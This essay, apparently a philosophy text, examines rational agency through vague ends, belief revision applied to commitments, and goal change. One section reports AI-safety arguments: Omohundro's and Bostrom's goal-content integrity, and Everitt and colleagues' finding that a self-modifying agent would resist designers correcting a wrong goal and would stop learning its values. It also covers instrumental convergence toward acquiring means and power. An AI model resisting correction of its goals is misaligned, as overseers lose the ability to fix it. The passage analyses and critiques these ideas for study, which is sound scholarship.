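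Tenenbaum still allows for preferences, as long as a person's ends produce them. Someone building a house prefers bricks to straw because bricks make a better house. A hiker prefers the trail that is better for everything she wants from a walk, just as the director prefers N to N-minus. A father who leaves an important football match to comfort his child has a further end of putting his child's welfare before his team. The director has no further end that covers both the nurse and the scanner, so on this theory she may buy either.

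Tenenbaum's account also permits the popular choices in Allais's gambles. He argues that a person who knows she will get the money can do something different from a person who can only try to get it. She therefore doesn't have to treat a sure prize as a gamble with a 100 percent chance of success.

### Knowing that a vague end has failed

The woman who has worked on a book for a decade has no exact standard for how good it must be or when she must finish. But if she is eighty and has written only three chapters, she knows she has failed. She can know this without knowing the last day she could have saved the book, just as anyone can know that five grains of sand aren't a heap.

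The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) objects that such aims are graded rather than vague. On this view, less pain is always better, and it would be strange to want a book to reach some vague level of sufficiency. Tenenbaum can accept much of this, because he thinks an end usually has better and worse versions and people should prefer the better ones when nothing else is at stake. But ranking books from worse to better doesn't determine how many visits to her father a writer should give up for a better book.

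Erasmus Mayr asks how a policy like "work on it often enough" can guide someone deciding what to do this afternoon. Tenenbaum answers with the example of a skydiver at the open door of a plane. She has to jump soon, before the crew closes the door, but no theory could specify the exact moment. People who can't trust themselves to act soon enough should adopt stricter policies, such as writing 2,000 words a week. The figure is somewhat arbitrary, and a person who follows it too rigidly will sometimes work on afternoons that would have been better spent on something else.

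Sarah Paul suspects that people need more than this. Neglecting a project now and then may be fine, but people who allow themselves a few lapses often take many. The best way to avoid too many may be to treat every lapse as a fault, even though that is stricter than the project requires. Bratman's norm of stability would then be useful even if Tenenbaum is right that it isn't a basic principle of rationality.

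Chrisoula Andreou doubts that anyone can be irrational over a decade without being irrational at some moment in it. She suggests that a woman who watches television instead of writing may already be frittering her life away, just as a person in the middle of the road is already crossing it. Tenenbaum replies that frittering away a life is more like killing someone. He argues that an attacker wasn't killing a man who survives, and that the woman wasn't frittering her life away this year if she changes her ways next year.

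### Acceptable results and wasted money

Andreou, who made this objection in a published symposium on Tenenbaum's book, also thinks that "good enough" is too low a standard. It seems irrational for the self-torturer to stop at setting 0, which she finds satisfactory, when she would have found setting 20 great. Andreou proposes sorting the options into categories such as terrible, satisfactory and great, which can be ranked even though the self-torturer's preferences run in a circle. When a person prefers some other option to each one she could choose, she should take one from the highest category available.

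Tenenbaum accepts such categories within a single end, as when a meal is superb or merely pretty good. He doubts that anything could justify a verdict on money and pain together except the strength of the agent's desires, which he rejects as a guide. He also suggests that the difference between the two views may be mostly notational. But if Andreou is right, a rational agent needs at least a coarse ranking of her options overall. The director could supply one by rating both the nurse and the scanner "good", without closing the gap in her ranking.

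Tenenbaum and Andreou also disagree about a man called Larry, who can't rank a career in football against staying at home with his children. He chooses football and spends $200 on a ball and net. Ten minutes later he changes his mind and has to spend another $200 on a DVD about being a stay-at-home father. Tenenbaum thinks Larry is not irrational, unless he does this so often that he no longer has enough money. Andreou answers that Larry could have had the same life with $200 more, and that a rational person should avoid such waste even when it is small.

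Andreou seems right about Larry. A director with his habits would pay the broker $500 to get back the nurse she started with, and her only defence would be that the clinic could afford it. Tenenbaum could avoid this result by adding a rule like Petersen's, which forbids ending up with something worse than an earlier plan would have secured. The theory would then be stricter but still wouldn't require a complete ranking.

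### Ends that may be out of reach

The theory works best when people know how to achieve their ends. John Brunero describes Patty, the chair of a philosophy department, who wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. The only method she knows will work is blackmail, which she refuses to use. Instead she lobbies a committee and writes a detailed request, without being sure that either will help. She knowingly fails to take sufficient means to her end, which Tenenbaum's first demand forbids, yet she seems rational.

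Tenenbaum answers that Patty's end is to *try* to get a hire, and lobbying is enough for that. Brunero objects that Patty would say she wants a hire, not an attempt at one. He also imagines a second Patty, who only has to collect paperwork from the mathematics building but has a phobia of going there. She could equally say that she is only trying, even though her fear makes her less effective.

In reply, Tenenbaum compares an end to an order. If a superior ordered Patty to get a hire, she would have to say she couldn't promise one, and a reasonable superior would then tell her to do her best. He is less certain about the second Patty. If she finds the building so unpleasant that avoiding it has become one of her ends, he thinks no theory of this kind should call her irrational.

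Paul points out that people are uncertain of achieving most of the ends they care about, including careers, long relationships and a life without serious pain. She thinks that people who are really trying judge themselves by success. A runner could stay out all night and still try to finish a marathon the next day, but a rational runner would go to bed because she wants to finish. Tenenbaum replies that there are better and worse ways of trying, and that someone who is trying to do something prefers the means most likely to work.

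This deals with the runner's case if nothing else is at stake. If the party also matters to her, she has to decide how much she is willing to risk the race for it. Tenenbaum leaves that to whatever priorities she has set among her ends, and he admits that his account of risk needs more work. This is the least satisfying part of the theory, because a person's ends may not give her an answer in the very cases where decision theory is most useful.

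### Doing mathematics mathematically

In *After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay in The Gradient on the design of AI systems, Grietzer makes the more radical claim that rational people don't have goals and that rational AI systems shouldn't have them either. Grietzer argues that people instead have practices, a term adapted from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. A practice is a network of actions, dispositions to act, standards for judging actions, and resources, and it develops as people take part in it.

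The main example is mathematics, as the mathematician Terence Tao describes it. Good mathematics has many separate merits, such as elegant proofs and strong theorems, but Tao thinks the best work also builds on earlier achievements and leads to further ones. A mathematician who wants the field to flourish can therefore usually help most, within the field, by doing excellent mathematics. Grietzer summarizes this as "promote x x-ingly". Likewise, a person who cares about honesty tries to spread it honestly.

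The formula suits only activities in which good work usually leads to more good work, for instance by producing new methods or training other people. Grietzer calls this the material efficacy condition and allows exceptions. For example, if a billionaire promised mathematics $100 billion on condition that the mathematician Jacob Lurie did some long division by hand, Lurie could help mathematics most by doing the division, even though it would not be good mathematical work.

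Grietzer adds a restriction on means to Tenenbaum's theory. Tenenbaum would let a scientist spread the truth by any sufficient means that didn't conflict with her other ends. Grietzer draws on Liam Kofi Bright's work on fraud to argue that scientists who cared only about maximising truth would resort to bribery, slander and propaganda to promote whatever each of them believed. When scientists instead submit their work to one another, their colleagues can catch their mistakes.

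The limits of a practice are harder to identify. A mathematician is doing mathematics when she writes a proof, but Grietzer is unsure whether she is also doing it when she takes the bus to the office or buys amphetamines. Practices also compete for time and money. Grietzer answers that people should settle such matters kindly, honestly and carefully, and that these virtues are themselves practices that apply to everything a person does. This is good advice, but a director who follows it may still not know whether to buy the scanner.

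Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had already proposed a model in 2024 that allows for the director's position. In the first of its three stages, a person evaluates the options by each of her values separately. She then weighs the values against each other where she can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she uses a decision procedure that works with an incomplete ranking. The director's table of patients, months and cash belongs to the first stage, and her preference for N over N-minus comes from the second. For AI systems, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing people's preferences with standards that suit the system's role, such as those of a good assistant, and they want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate those standards.

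### Whether a practice is just another goal

The obvious reply to Tenenbaum and Grietzer is that "finish this book" and "keep mathematics going" are themselves goals, and that a theorist can write a utility function for either.

Some of this dispute is about words. If "goal" covers activities as well as results, a mathematician has the goal of doing mathematics well, and Grietzer's opening claim is false. Grietzer is really denying that people aim at results whose value is separate from the actions that produce them. Grietzer also accepts that some utility function will fit a practitioner's choices, as one fits any behaviour, and even supplies one. For honesty it would be:

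*utility of an action = f(honesty of the action) + g(expected honesty of the agent's later actions)*

Both *f* and *g* have upper limits, and the limit on *g* is lower. Suppose *f* runs from 0 to 10 and *g* from 0 to 3. A politician could tell a lie that would win her an office where she could be far more open for years. If she tells the truth, she scores 9 + 1 = 10, and if she lies, she scores 1 + 3 = 4, so she tells the truth. She might still accept a small loss of openness now for a large gain later, since 8 + 2.5 = 10.5, which is more than 10.

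An agent who maximised the total honesty of her actions would tell the lie, so the two agents differ in what they do, not just in how we describe them. The formula also gives special weight to whatever the politician is doing now. Today, a lie she might tell tomorrow counts only as one of her many later actions, so she could hope to tell it for the sake of greater honesty afterwards, but when tomorrow came she would refuse. She maximises something each day but has no fixed ranking of the ways her life might go, which a critic could reasonably call a defect.

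Grietzer also denies that the value of a practice applies to every comparison. Grietzer thinks there are only arbitrary answers to questions such as whether it would be good to fill the universe with separate copies of classical Greek philosophy. On this view, a philosopher never needs those answers, because she has to compare only the directions in which her own work might take philosophy.

The difficulty with Tenenbaum's projects is vagueness. Elson describes a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path, in the ten hours before nightfall. If a cairn takes exactly 15 stones and each takes half an hour to move, he should watch television for two and a half hours and then start. With a real cairn, no exact number is correct. A theorist can respond with a set of utility functions, one for each reasonable number of stones, and whether to call that set a goal is a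 verbal question. But Tenenbaum and Elson still disagree about whether the shepherd could make a mistake by starting five minutes too early. Elson's account implies that he could, though perhaps nobody could tell, while Tenenbaum's implies that he makes no such mistake as long as he builds an acceptable cairn and gets an acceptable amount of rest.

A utility function for one project also doesn't compare that project with another. The woman with the unfinished book could have one function for the book and another for her father's care. To combine them, she would need to know how much worse a book she would accept in exchange for another month with him, and her commitment to finishing the book doesn't determine that.

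## What revision does to an agent's goals

The woman with the unfinished book could also solve her problem by giving up the book. Being a unified agent includes being able to revise one's ends, so in principle she could revise any of hers. But people say their goals have changed in several kinds of situations, and in some of these the goals have stayed the same.

### Four kinds of change

A writer who stops writing in the mornings and starts dictating on the train has changed her means, but her end is still a finished book. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "final goal" to mean an end that someone pursues for its own sake. He expects any intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as it learns more.

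Now suppose she had only wanted to write something good about her town, and then decides to write a short history of the canal. Any book that achieves the new goal would also achieve the old one, so she has kept her goal and added to it. But a long study of the town's churches, which would have been a success before, would now be a failure. The addition can also create a conflict, for example if the canal's records are 200 miles from her father's house.

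She might instead reread her diaries and conclude that she has been writing mainly to impress him. If she is right, this was true all along, and only her beliefs about her goals have changed. Or she might stop caring whether the book exists. This is the only one of the four cases in which she plainly gives up a final goal.

It can be hard to tell whether someone has discovered what he already valued or started to value something else. In *The Revenge of Reason*, Wolfendale uses the example of the mathematical physicist Jonathan Gorard, who had always been the cleverest person in the room. Then he struggled with a problem that another student solved at once. He concluded that he wasn't "that guy", and felt free to work on applied problems that he found more interesting. Wolfendale thinks people construct themselves through their responses to such conflicts, and denies that they have an authentic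 core waiting to be found. But discovering a preference and forming a new one sometimes have different implications about the past. If Gorard had already spent his free evenings on applied problems, it would be natural to say he discovered that he preferred them.

People also choose to change their ends. In Bostrom's example, someone who doesn't particularly like children decides to have one, expecting to value the child for its own sake.

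### Three commitments and too little money

A foundation stops paying the clinic's yearly grant of $60,000, and the director expects no replacement. The clinic's income is now $500,000 a year (all figures are invented). Its basic service costs $380,000, Saturday sessions for 400 patients cost $90,000, and the promised nurse would cost $70,000, for a total of $540,000. The director could have paid for all three if the grant had continued.

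She can no longer treat everyone she safely could, keep her promise to the staff and keep the clinic solvent. But she could drop any one of these commitments and meet the other two:

- If she ends the Saturday sessions, she spends $450,000.
- If she takes back her promise of a nurse, she spends $470,000.
- If she gives up solvency, she can pay for both until the reserves run out.

Each choice removes the conflict, so she can't use consistency to choose among them. A rule of giving up as little as possible doesn't help either, because each choice means giving up one of her three commitments. She could also weaken two of them by hiring a nurse for half the week and opening on alternate Saturdays, at a total cost of $460,000. She could even restore consistency by refusing to believe the foundation's letter, but she has good evidence that it is genuine.

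### Ranking commitments by how firmly she holds them

Logicians have studied the same problem for beliefs. The standard theory is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that contains all its logical consequences. Nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted the set as what a person is *committed* to believing (*Logic of Belief Revision*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

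There are three ways to change such a set, K. *Contraction*, K ÷ *p*, removes the sentence *p* along with enough others that the remainder doesn't imply it. *Expansion*, K + *p*, adds *p* and whatever follows from it. *Revision*, K \* *p*, adds *p* and removes enough to keep the set consistent. An equation named after Levi defines revision by the other two:

K \* *p* = (K ÷ not-*p*) + *p*

To accept a surprising fact, a person first stops believing that it is false and then adds it to their beliefs. The theory was made for beliefs, but we can apply it to the director by writing her commitments as sentences such as "I shall hire the nurse". Her three commitments together imply that she has the money for all of them, which is false if the grant has gone. So before she can add the sentence "The grant has gone", she has to remove at least one of the commitments.

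*Belief Revision* points out that logic doesn't determine which sentences to remove. Gärdenfors proposed ranking them by *entrenchment*, which *Ranking Theory* describes as how firmly a person holds each one. When two sentences can't both stay, she keeps the more entrenched one. Gärdenfors proved that a person's revisions obey the theory's axioms exactly when some such ranking generates them. If the director holds solvency most firmly, then the promise, then the number of patients, she will end the Saturday sessions. If she ranks the number of patients above the promise instead, she will take back the promise.

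*Belief Revision* notes that such a ranking might have a logical basis but might also reflect personal preferences. Evidence can determine much of the ranking of beliefs. The director has better evidence for what the letter says than for a rumour that the foundation will change its mind, so she holds the first belief more firmly, whether or not she likes it. Ends have no exact equivalent of evidence, but her reasons do support some of their ranking. The clinic can't treat patients or employ nurses for long if it is bankrupt, so her other commitments give her a reason to keep it solvent. She also needs her staff to release her from the promise, whereas she can cancel the Saturday sessions by herself. This is a reason to ask the staff first, but it doesn't show that the promise matters more than treating 400 people.

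If she ranks one commitment above the other because she cares about it more, she is relying on preferences again, though in a limited way. She can use the ranking to decide which commitment to give up when she can't keep both. She can't use it to choose between the nurse and the scanner in the original example, because both purchases were compatible with all her commitments. It also doesn't determine how many patients would make up for a broken promise. If she used it to make every choice, she would be giving one commitment absolute priority, which causes problems with small risks.

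Gärdenfors uses a complete ranking, which the director cannot provide. The philosophers Sten Lindström and Wlodek Rabinowicz developed a version that allows gaps, and it describes the director well. In their version, a person's commitments and new information may permit several revisions without requiring any particular one.

The original theory also offers little guidance if the clinic loses a second grant the following year. After the first loss, it gives the director a new set of commitments but no new ranking of them to use in the next revision. Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory solves this problem for beliefs. It assigns each belief a numerical degree of firmness and provides a rule for changing all the numbers when new information arrives. To use such a rule for her ends, the director would need to assign numbers to them too.

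### A change that the agent can see coming

The director lost the grant unexpectedly, but a foreseen change raises a different problem. Suppose a more decided director has ordered a scanner. In January she would pay up to $1,000 to have the nurse instead. But she goes to a trade fair every May and knows that by June she will prefer the scanner by the same amount. A broker will exchange one purchase for the other, in either direction, for $500. If she pays him another $300 in January, he will make the exchange permanent.

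| Plan | Ends with | Total paid | Rank in January | Rank in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange in January and keep the nurse | Nurse | $500 | 1 | 3 |
| Exchange permanently in January | Nurse | $800 | 2 | 4 |
| Refuse every exchange | Scanner | $0 | 3 | 1 |
| Exchange in January and back again in June | Scanner | $1,000 | 4 | 2 |

If she forgets about the fair, she will exchange twice and pay $1,000 for the scanner she already had, which is a waste by her standards in both months. If she remembers, she can avoid the waste, but she still can't get the result she wants most in January, because she would undo it in June. Her best available plan is to pay $300 to stop herself, which by her January standards is a loss she would have avoided if her ends had stayed the same.

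In each month, her preferences are complete and free of cycles, and a utility function could represent them. So an agent can be coherent at each time, even in the most demanding sense, and still suffer a loss of this kind. Resolute choice would prevent the loss, but in June she would have to act against the preferences she has then.

A change that comes from learning is different. Suppose the director who gave a working scanner 100, the nurse 60 and an idle scanner 0 has an even chance of finding a technician. If she has to decide now, she hires the nurse and expects 60. If she can wait to find out, she will buy the scanner if there is a technician and hire the nurse if there isn't, so she expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80. By her present standards, she therefore has a reason to wait and let her later self decide. Bostrom notes that information never has negative value in the usual models,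 though these models assume, among other things, that the agent doesn't prefer ignorance and that others can't see what it knows.

The trade fair may be a similar case. If the director thinks the exhibitors will teach her something true about scanners, she should welcome the preference she will have in June. If she thinks they will only impress her without informing her, she should pay for the permanent exchange. An agent has little cause to guard against revising her ends for reasons she would already accept. It is harder to say what she should do when her later reasons will be ones she can't yet recognise as reasons, as may happen to people who become parents.

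### The argument that rational agents keep their goals

The director who pays $300 is protecting her present goal from her future self. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, predicted that almost all advanced AI systems would similarly protect their utility functions. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a lecture transcript on the same subject, he imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them, after which it would work against everything it had wanted. An agent that can foresee such a change has a reason, given its present goal, to prevent it.

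An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom calls this *goal-content integrity*. The argument is meant to hold whatever the goals are. It is one case of what he calls instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones.

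*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when the argument succeeds. It describes an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a command that would replace its utility function with one that always gives 1, the highest value. Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

Suppose that later utilities count for less, each step 0.9 times as much as the one before. A utility of 1 at every step is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. Suppose also that the agent expects to average 0.5 if it keeps playing well, for a total of 5, and that it would stop trying to win after the change and score nothing by its original function. These figures are invented, but they follow the paper's definitions:

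| Type of agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hedonistic*: judges each future step by the utility function it will have then | 5 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| *Ignorant*: uses its present function, but assumes it will go on playing as it does now | 5 | 5 | May do either |
| *Realistic*: uses its present function and predicts how the change would affect its play | 5 | 0 | Keeps its goal |

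Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will choose actions optimal by its original utility function. The agent can rewrite its code to run faster, but it won't make itself worse at serving its original goal. So to preserve its goals, an agent must be able to anticipate the effects of a change and must judge them by its current utility function.

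They also point out that a realistic agent given the wrong goal would resist its designers' attempts to correct it, and that one built to learn its values gradually would have a reason to stop learning. Such an agent may keep revising its beliefs and methods, but it would not revise its utility function.

Omohundro and Bostrom allow for exceptions. An agent might delete part of its utility function if storing it used more resources than that part was worth. It might openly adopt a goal of honouring agreements, or of taking revenge on anyone who harmed it, so that others would trust it or leave it alone. Bostrom adds that an agent might change its goals because other people have preferences about them, or because one of its goals is to become, say, more compassionate. In these cases the agent changes a goal because doing so serves the goals it already has.

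How much follows from goal preservation is a separate question. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what promoting a goal is, and doubts that the existing accounts will support that reasoning. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that even if agents with many different goals would find some of the same subgoals useful, the leading arguments don't establish the much stronger claim that they would pursue those subgoals with catastrophic results.

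### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. The case for instrumental convergence relies on means-rationality alone. But they argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

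Suppose the woman writes her usual two pages on Monday and gives up the book that night. She writes nothing on Tuesday, but by then finishing the book is no longer her goal. So she does not neglect her writing on either day while she has that goal.

The obvious objection is that keeping a goal is itself a means to achieving it. On Monday night she still wants to finish the book, and she knows she never will unless she goes on wanting to. Southan, Ward and Semler agree that it is normally irrational to give up something one will need to achieve a goal, but they make an exception when that thing is the goal itself, because by the time the agent fails to achieve the goal, it no longer has it.

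This exception is hard to justify. If the woman burned her only notes on Monday while still intending to write the book, she would be irrational on Monday, even if she died on Tuesday before she had failed at anything. Her mistake would be to destroy notes she believed she needed for the book.

The wide-scope norm of means-end coherence suggests that the timing argument does work when an agent arranges to lose an intention she still has. The woman who intends to finish the book can comply with the norm by giving up that intention, so she violates nothing if she decides on Monday night to abandon the book. But suppose that, while still intending to finish it, she books a hypnotist to remove the intention on Tuesday. She believes that she will finish only if she stays away from the hypnotist, and she doesn't intend to stay away, so her attitudes on Monday violate the norm. An artificial agent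 that edited its own goals while still pursuing them would resemble the woman who books the hypnotist.

Southan, Ward and Semler are arguing about what rationality forbids, not what agents will do. They don't deny that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. Everitt and colleagues describe a realistic agent that chooses whatever best serves its present utility function. Such an agent will keep that function even if changing it would not be irrational. The timing argument matters more for agents whose ends, like people's, are intentions they can reconsider.

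Such agents may still go wrong by changing their ends too often. A man might take up the violin, then Greek, then boat-building, and drop each as soon as it got difficult. At each moment he is taking suitable means to his current end. If Tenenbaum is right about irrationality over time, which Andreou (2023) questions, this man could be irrational over a decade even if Southan, Ward and Semler are correct about every moment of it.

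People also have more ordinary reasons to stick to their goals. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, review evidence that people remain strongly attached to goals they have chosen. Psychologists often treat this tendency as a bias, but Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue that it saves mental effort, protects a project from distractions, and keeps people motivated without immediate reward. These advantages resemble the ones Bratman claims for stable plans. They support some reluctance to revise an end, but not a refusal to revise it.

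### Whether one fixed goal lies behind every revision

Someone might answer that the director who cancels the Saturday sessions, the couple who have a child and the woman who abandons her book have not changed their goals. Each may have been pursuing a higher goal throughout and revised only the means to it.

Sometimes an agent's commitment gives a true and informative explanation of why she revised her plans. Suppose the director cancels the Saturday sessions because she can treat more patients on weekday evenings for the same money. Her commitment to treating patients explains the change, and we can test that explanation. If the evenings turned out worse, she should bring the Saturday sessions back. If she refused, we would have to look for another explanation.

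A higher goal such as "living as she thinks best" explains much less. The woman served it by giving up her book, but finishing the book would have served it equally, and anything else she did deliberately would also have been consistent with it. Shah's method for fitting a utility function to any behaviour, which Everitt and colleagues also use, works for changes of ends too. One can define a function that gives the woman 1 for every year in which she has exactly the ends she actually had that year. It fits her whole life perfectly, but nobody could have used it to predict when she would give up the book.

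The case of the parents falls in between. Bostrom suggests that they may have a final goal of becoming people who care about someone else for that person's sake, or of having certain experiences and a certain role in society. Either goal could explain why they decide to have a child, and some couples might decide differently if they expected parenthood to leave them unmoved. But neither goal explains as well what they do afterwards. Few parents would exchange their daughter for another child who would make them slightly more caring people. By then they have a new goal, which the earlier one helped to produce but no longer controls.

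A fixed higher goal also fits badly with a unified system in which every commitment is open to revision. If the goal has definite content, such as treating patients, the agent could come to have reasons to change it, and she could keep it fixed only by exempting it from those reasons. If the goal has so little content that nothing would count as changing it, it can stay fixed, but it doesn't guide her.

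### Revising ends without limit

Wolfendale thinks no goal needs to be fixed. On his view, reason matters because it lets us revise the rules by which we think and live, not because it builds on certain foundations. This applies both to theory, where we can challenge any assumption or concept, and to action, where a free agent can reconsider any of its priorities, desires, principles and projects. *Artificial reason*, Newson's (2026) review of Wolfendale's book, traces the argument to Brandom's account of how people integrate their commitments. They do this in language, which they can always extend, so the process never has to stop at a final belief or goal.

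The philosopher Reza Negarestani holds a similar view. In a published conversation about his 2018 book *Intelligence and Spirit*, he and Mackay discuss the mind as a continuing project, not a thing with a fixed list of abilities. Negarestani treats intelligence as the work of deciding what to do with a mind and to what ends. He asks why an artificial general intelligence, a machine with at least the general abilities of a person, would want to make coffee that tastes good to humans.

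Negarestani means more by "intelligence" than Bostrom does, which is why this seems to contradict Bostrom's view that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, including making paperclips or counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and deliberately leaves open whether a fully *rational* agent would need something more. Negarestani also counts the ability to assess one's ends as part of intelligence. A machine that planned brilliantly but never questioned its interest in paperclips would be intelligent only in Bostrom's sense, though it would be just as powerful whichever definition we used.

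Newson's main objection is that Wolfendale ends up with a fixed goal: "We do have a final goal, which is the infinite revision of goals." Wolfendale argues that the only thing that matters necessarily is that something must matter, and concludes that everyone should care about freedom and promote its development. On this view, we are not free to give up our freedom. Newson adds that this merely renames what older ethical theories called "the good", as philosophers also do when they tell people to maximise utility.

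The objection is convincing against Wolfendale's ethics, because promoting freedom is a goal like any other. An agent devoted to it would compare its options by how much room they left for later revision. It might refuse to promise its staff a nurse, since promises reduce that room. But an agent can be able to revise any of its ends without having revision as an end, just as a chess player can resign any game without playing in order to resign. The director would reconsider her commitment to solvency if she had a good enough reason, but she may hope she never does.

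Newson also asks how people could judge that something is unjust, or decide which technologies to support, if nothing about people is fixed. They need standards to revise by. This would be a serious problem if an agent had to revise all her commitments at once, but it is less serious if she revises some while relying on others. The director relies on her concern for patients when she reconsiders how much debt the clinic can carry, and in another year she might rely on her view of debt to reconsider the number of patients. Newson suggests something similar, that people may have a nature that keeps changing but gives them definite needs at any given time. Revising this way does mean that where an agent ends up can depend on where she started and on the order in which problems came up, so two directors who began with different ends could both revise them carefully for forty years and never agree.

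### Whether every end commits an agent to acquiring means

Urbanomic's *Artificial Will* argues that Bostrom and Negarestani are both wrong to refuse to derive what an agent ought to pursue from facts about what intelligence is. As a result, neither finds any ends that all intelligent agents share. The essay uses Friedrich Nietzsche's idea of the will to power to argue that such ends exist. It reasons that an agent can achieve its ends only by such means as greater intelligence, creativity and resources, so whoever wills any end also wills the acquisition of means. Since this holds for every end, the essay concludes that acquiring means is the true end of intelligence, however often an agent revises its other ends.

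The early steps have some force, but the conclusion goes too far. Means-end coherence concerns only the means to ends an agent already has, and some ends need very little. A man who intends to sit quietly until lunch needs only a chair. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent might likewise give up intelligence that no longer helped it. If acquiring means were an end in itself, an agent would have a reason to continue even when more means would serve no other purpose. The argument doesn't show that acquiring means is an end in itself, and most people would consider a person who treated it as one a miser.

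The argument is stronger for agents who expect to revise their ends but don't know what the new ones will be. If the director thinks she may have different plans for the clinic next year, she has a reason to keep cash in the bank, because cash would help with nearly any of them. In the earlier comparison, this would count in favour of the boiler, which leaves the clinic with $62,000. But she has this reason only if she now cares about achieving whatever ends she will have later. A realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' sense, which judges the future by its present utility function, would have no reason to save for a successor with different goals.

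### Goals that depend partly on what an agent can understand

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor thinks that the relation between intelligence and goals is oblique. She rejects both the view that they are independent and the view that greater intelligence leads every agent to the same goals. The word "oblique" contrasts with Bostrom's picture of independence, a graph with intelligence and final goals on axes at right angles.

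Part of the argument is that some goals are available only to agents with certain abilities. An animal that can't do mathematics won't value an elegant proof, and an animal without a fairly complex brain is unlikely to live socially or have the values of social animals. Bostrom accepts some such limits, agreeing that a very unintelligent system may be unable to have very complex motivations. Taylor thinks the dependence goes further, because agents state their goals in terms of what they believe the world contains. When they learn otherwise, they have to translate their goals into new terms, which may distort them. Physicists who moved from Newton's theory to Einstein's, for example, couldn't match every old concept exactly with a new one. An agent could look for the translation with the least distortion, but distortion can be measured in many ways, and choosing one looks more like a preference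 than a result of reasoning.

Taylor, however, thinks an intelligent agent devoted to paperclips is possible and coherent, so intelligence doesn't force agents to agree. A defender of Bostrom can reply that this is nearly all Bostrom claimed, since his thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible in principle. That seems right, but people often use the thesis to predict what advanced agents will be like, and such predictions depend on whether some combinations are much more likely than others.

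Taylor's point about translation also applies to the clinic. The director committed herself to treating as many patients as is safe when treatment meant seeing someone in person. Suppose she learns that a nurse could help twice as many people by telephone, though less thoroughly. She has to decide whether a telephone call counts as treatment, and her original commitment doesn't settle this. She could give either answer without abandoning her end, but the two would lead to quite different clinics. The new knowledge forces her to make her end more specific but doesn't determine how.

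## Whether an agent must be unified

The clinic director could avoid deciding whether a telephone call counts as treatment. She could count calls when she reports to donors, leave them out when she plans the rota, and never compare the two. Her commitments on this point would no longer be unified, though she would still have reasons for doing both things. Some philosophers think that nothing could be an agent without unity. Others think that people very often lack it and still act rationally.

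### Korsgaard on making oneself an agent

Christine Korsgaard defends the first view, most fully in *Self-Constitution* (2009). Her argument has roughly five steps:

1. An action belongs to the agent as a whole. If a man's knee jerks, something in him produces the movement, but he hasn't acted.
2. People are self-conscious, so they can notice a desire and ask whether to act on it. Until they answer, the desire doesn't settle what they do.
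3. To answer, a person needs a principle for choosing among her desires, and she has to regard the principle as her own. If she only waited to see which desire was strongest, the desire would decide and she would not.
4. The principle has to be general. If it covered only this desire on this occasion, nothing would distinguish the person who chooses from the desire she happens to act on.
5. So a person who chooses on general principles makes herself into something over and above her desires. Korsgaard calls this self-constitution, and she holds that every action succeeds or fails by how well it unifies the agent.

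The last step relies on a comparison with things that have a function. A house that lets in the rain is a bad house, because sheltering people is part of what a house is, so we need no separate argument that houses ought to keep the rain out. Korsgaard thinks an action that leaves its agent divided is defective in the same way.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Korsgaard allows the principle to be provisional, so a director who buys a scanner because it will help more patients may revise her principle when an exception turns up. But the director can't treat the number of patients as a good reason today and ignore it tomorrow unless she can point to a difference. A critic might object that a man who takes the long way home on a whim is acting, though it is hard to say what his principle is. Korsgaard can answer that he accepts a principle permitting whims when nothing else is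 at stake. That seems right, but such a permissive principle doesn't unify him very much.

The director could also hold that when her commitments favour neither of two purchases, she may choose either and should then keep to her choice. This permissive principle is general and she endorses it, but it leaves the nurse and the scanner unranked. So even if Korsgaard's argument succeeds, the unity it requires doesn't include a complete preference ordering.

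In a 1989 paper on personal identity, Korsgaard gave a more modest argument. A person has only one body. If the two halves of her brain disagreed about where to go, they would have to reach some agreement before she could go anywhere. This is convincing, but it requires agreement only about what to do next. The accountant who rejects suspicious investments at work and buys them at weekends also has only one body, and she can still act in both settings.

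### Agents and shmagents

David Enoch replied to arguments like Korsgaard's in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Even if Korsgaard is right that nothing counts as an agent unless it aims at unity, someone could still ask why they should be an agent and not a *shmagent*, Enoch's word for something very like an agent that lacks the aim. A shmagent might think about lunch, make plans and go out to buy a sandwich, but it wouldn't perform "actions" in Korsgaard's sense.

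Enoch compares this with chess. Perhaps trying for checkmate is part of playing chess, so a man who moves the pieces to make pretty patterns isn't playing. Telling him so gives him no reason to try for checkmate unless he already has a reason to play chess.

The usual reply is that people can't stop being agents the way they can stop playing chess. Luca Ferrero points out that wondering whether to take up or leave an activity is deliberating, and deliberating is an exercise of agency, so a person who wonders whether to give up agency is still engaged in it. David Velleman adds that only an agent can ask Enoch's question, because asking for a reason is something agents do, and she can answer it by the standards she already has as an agent.

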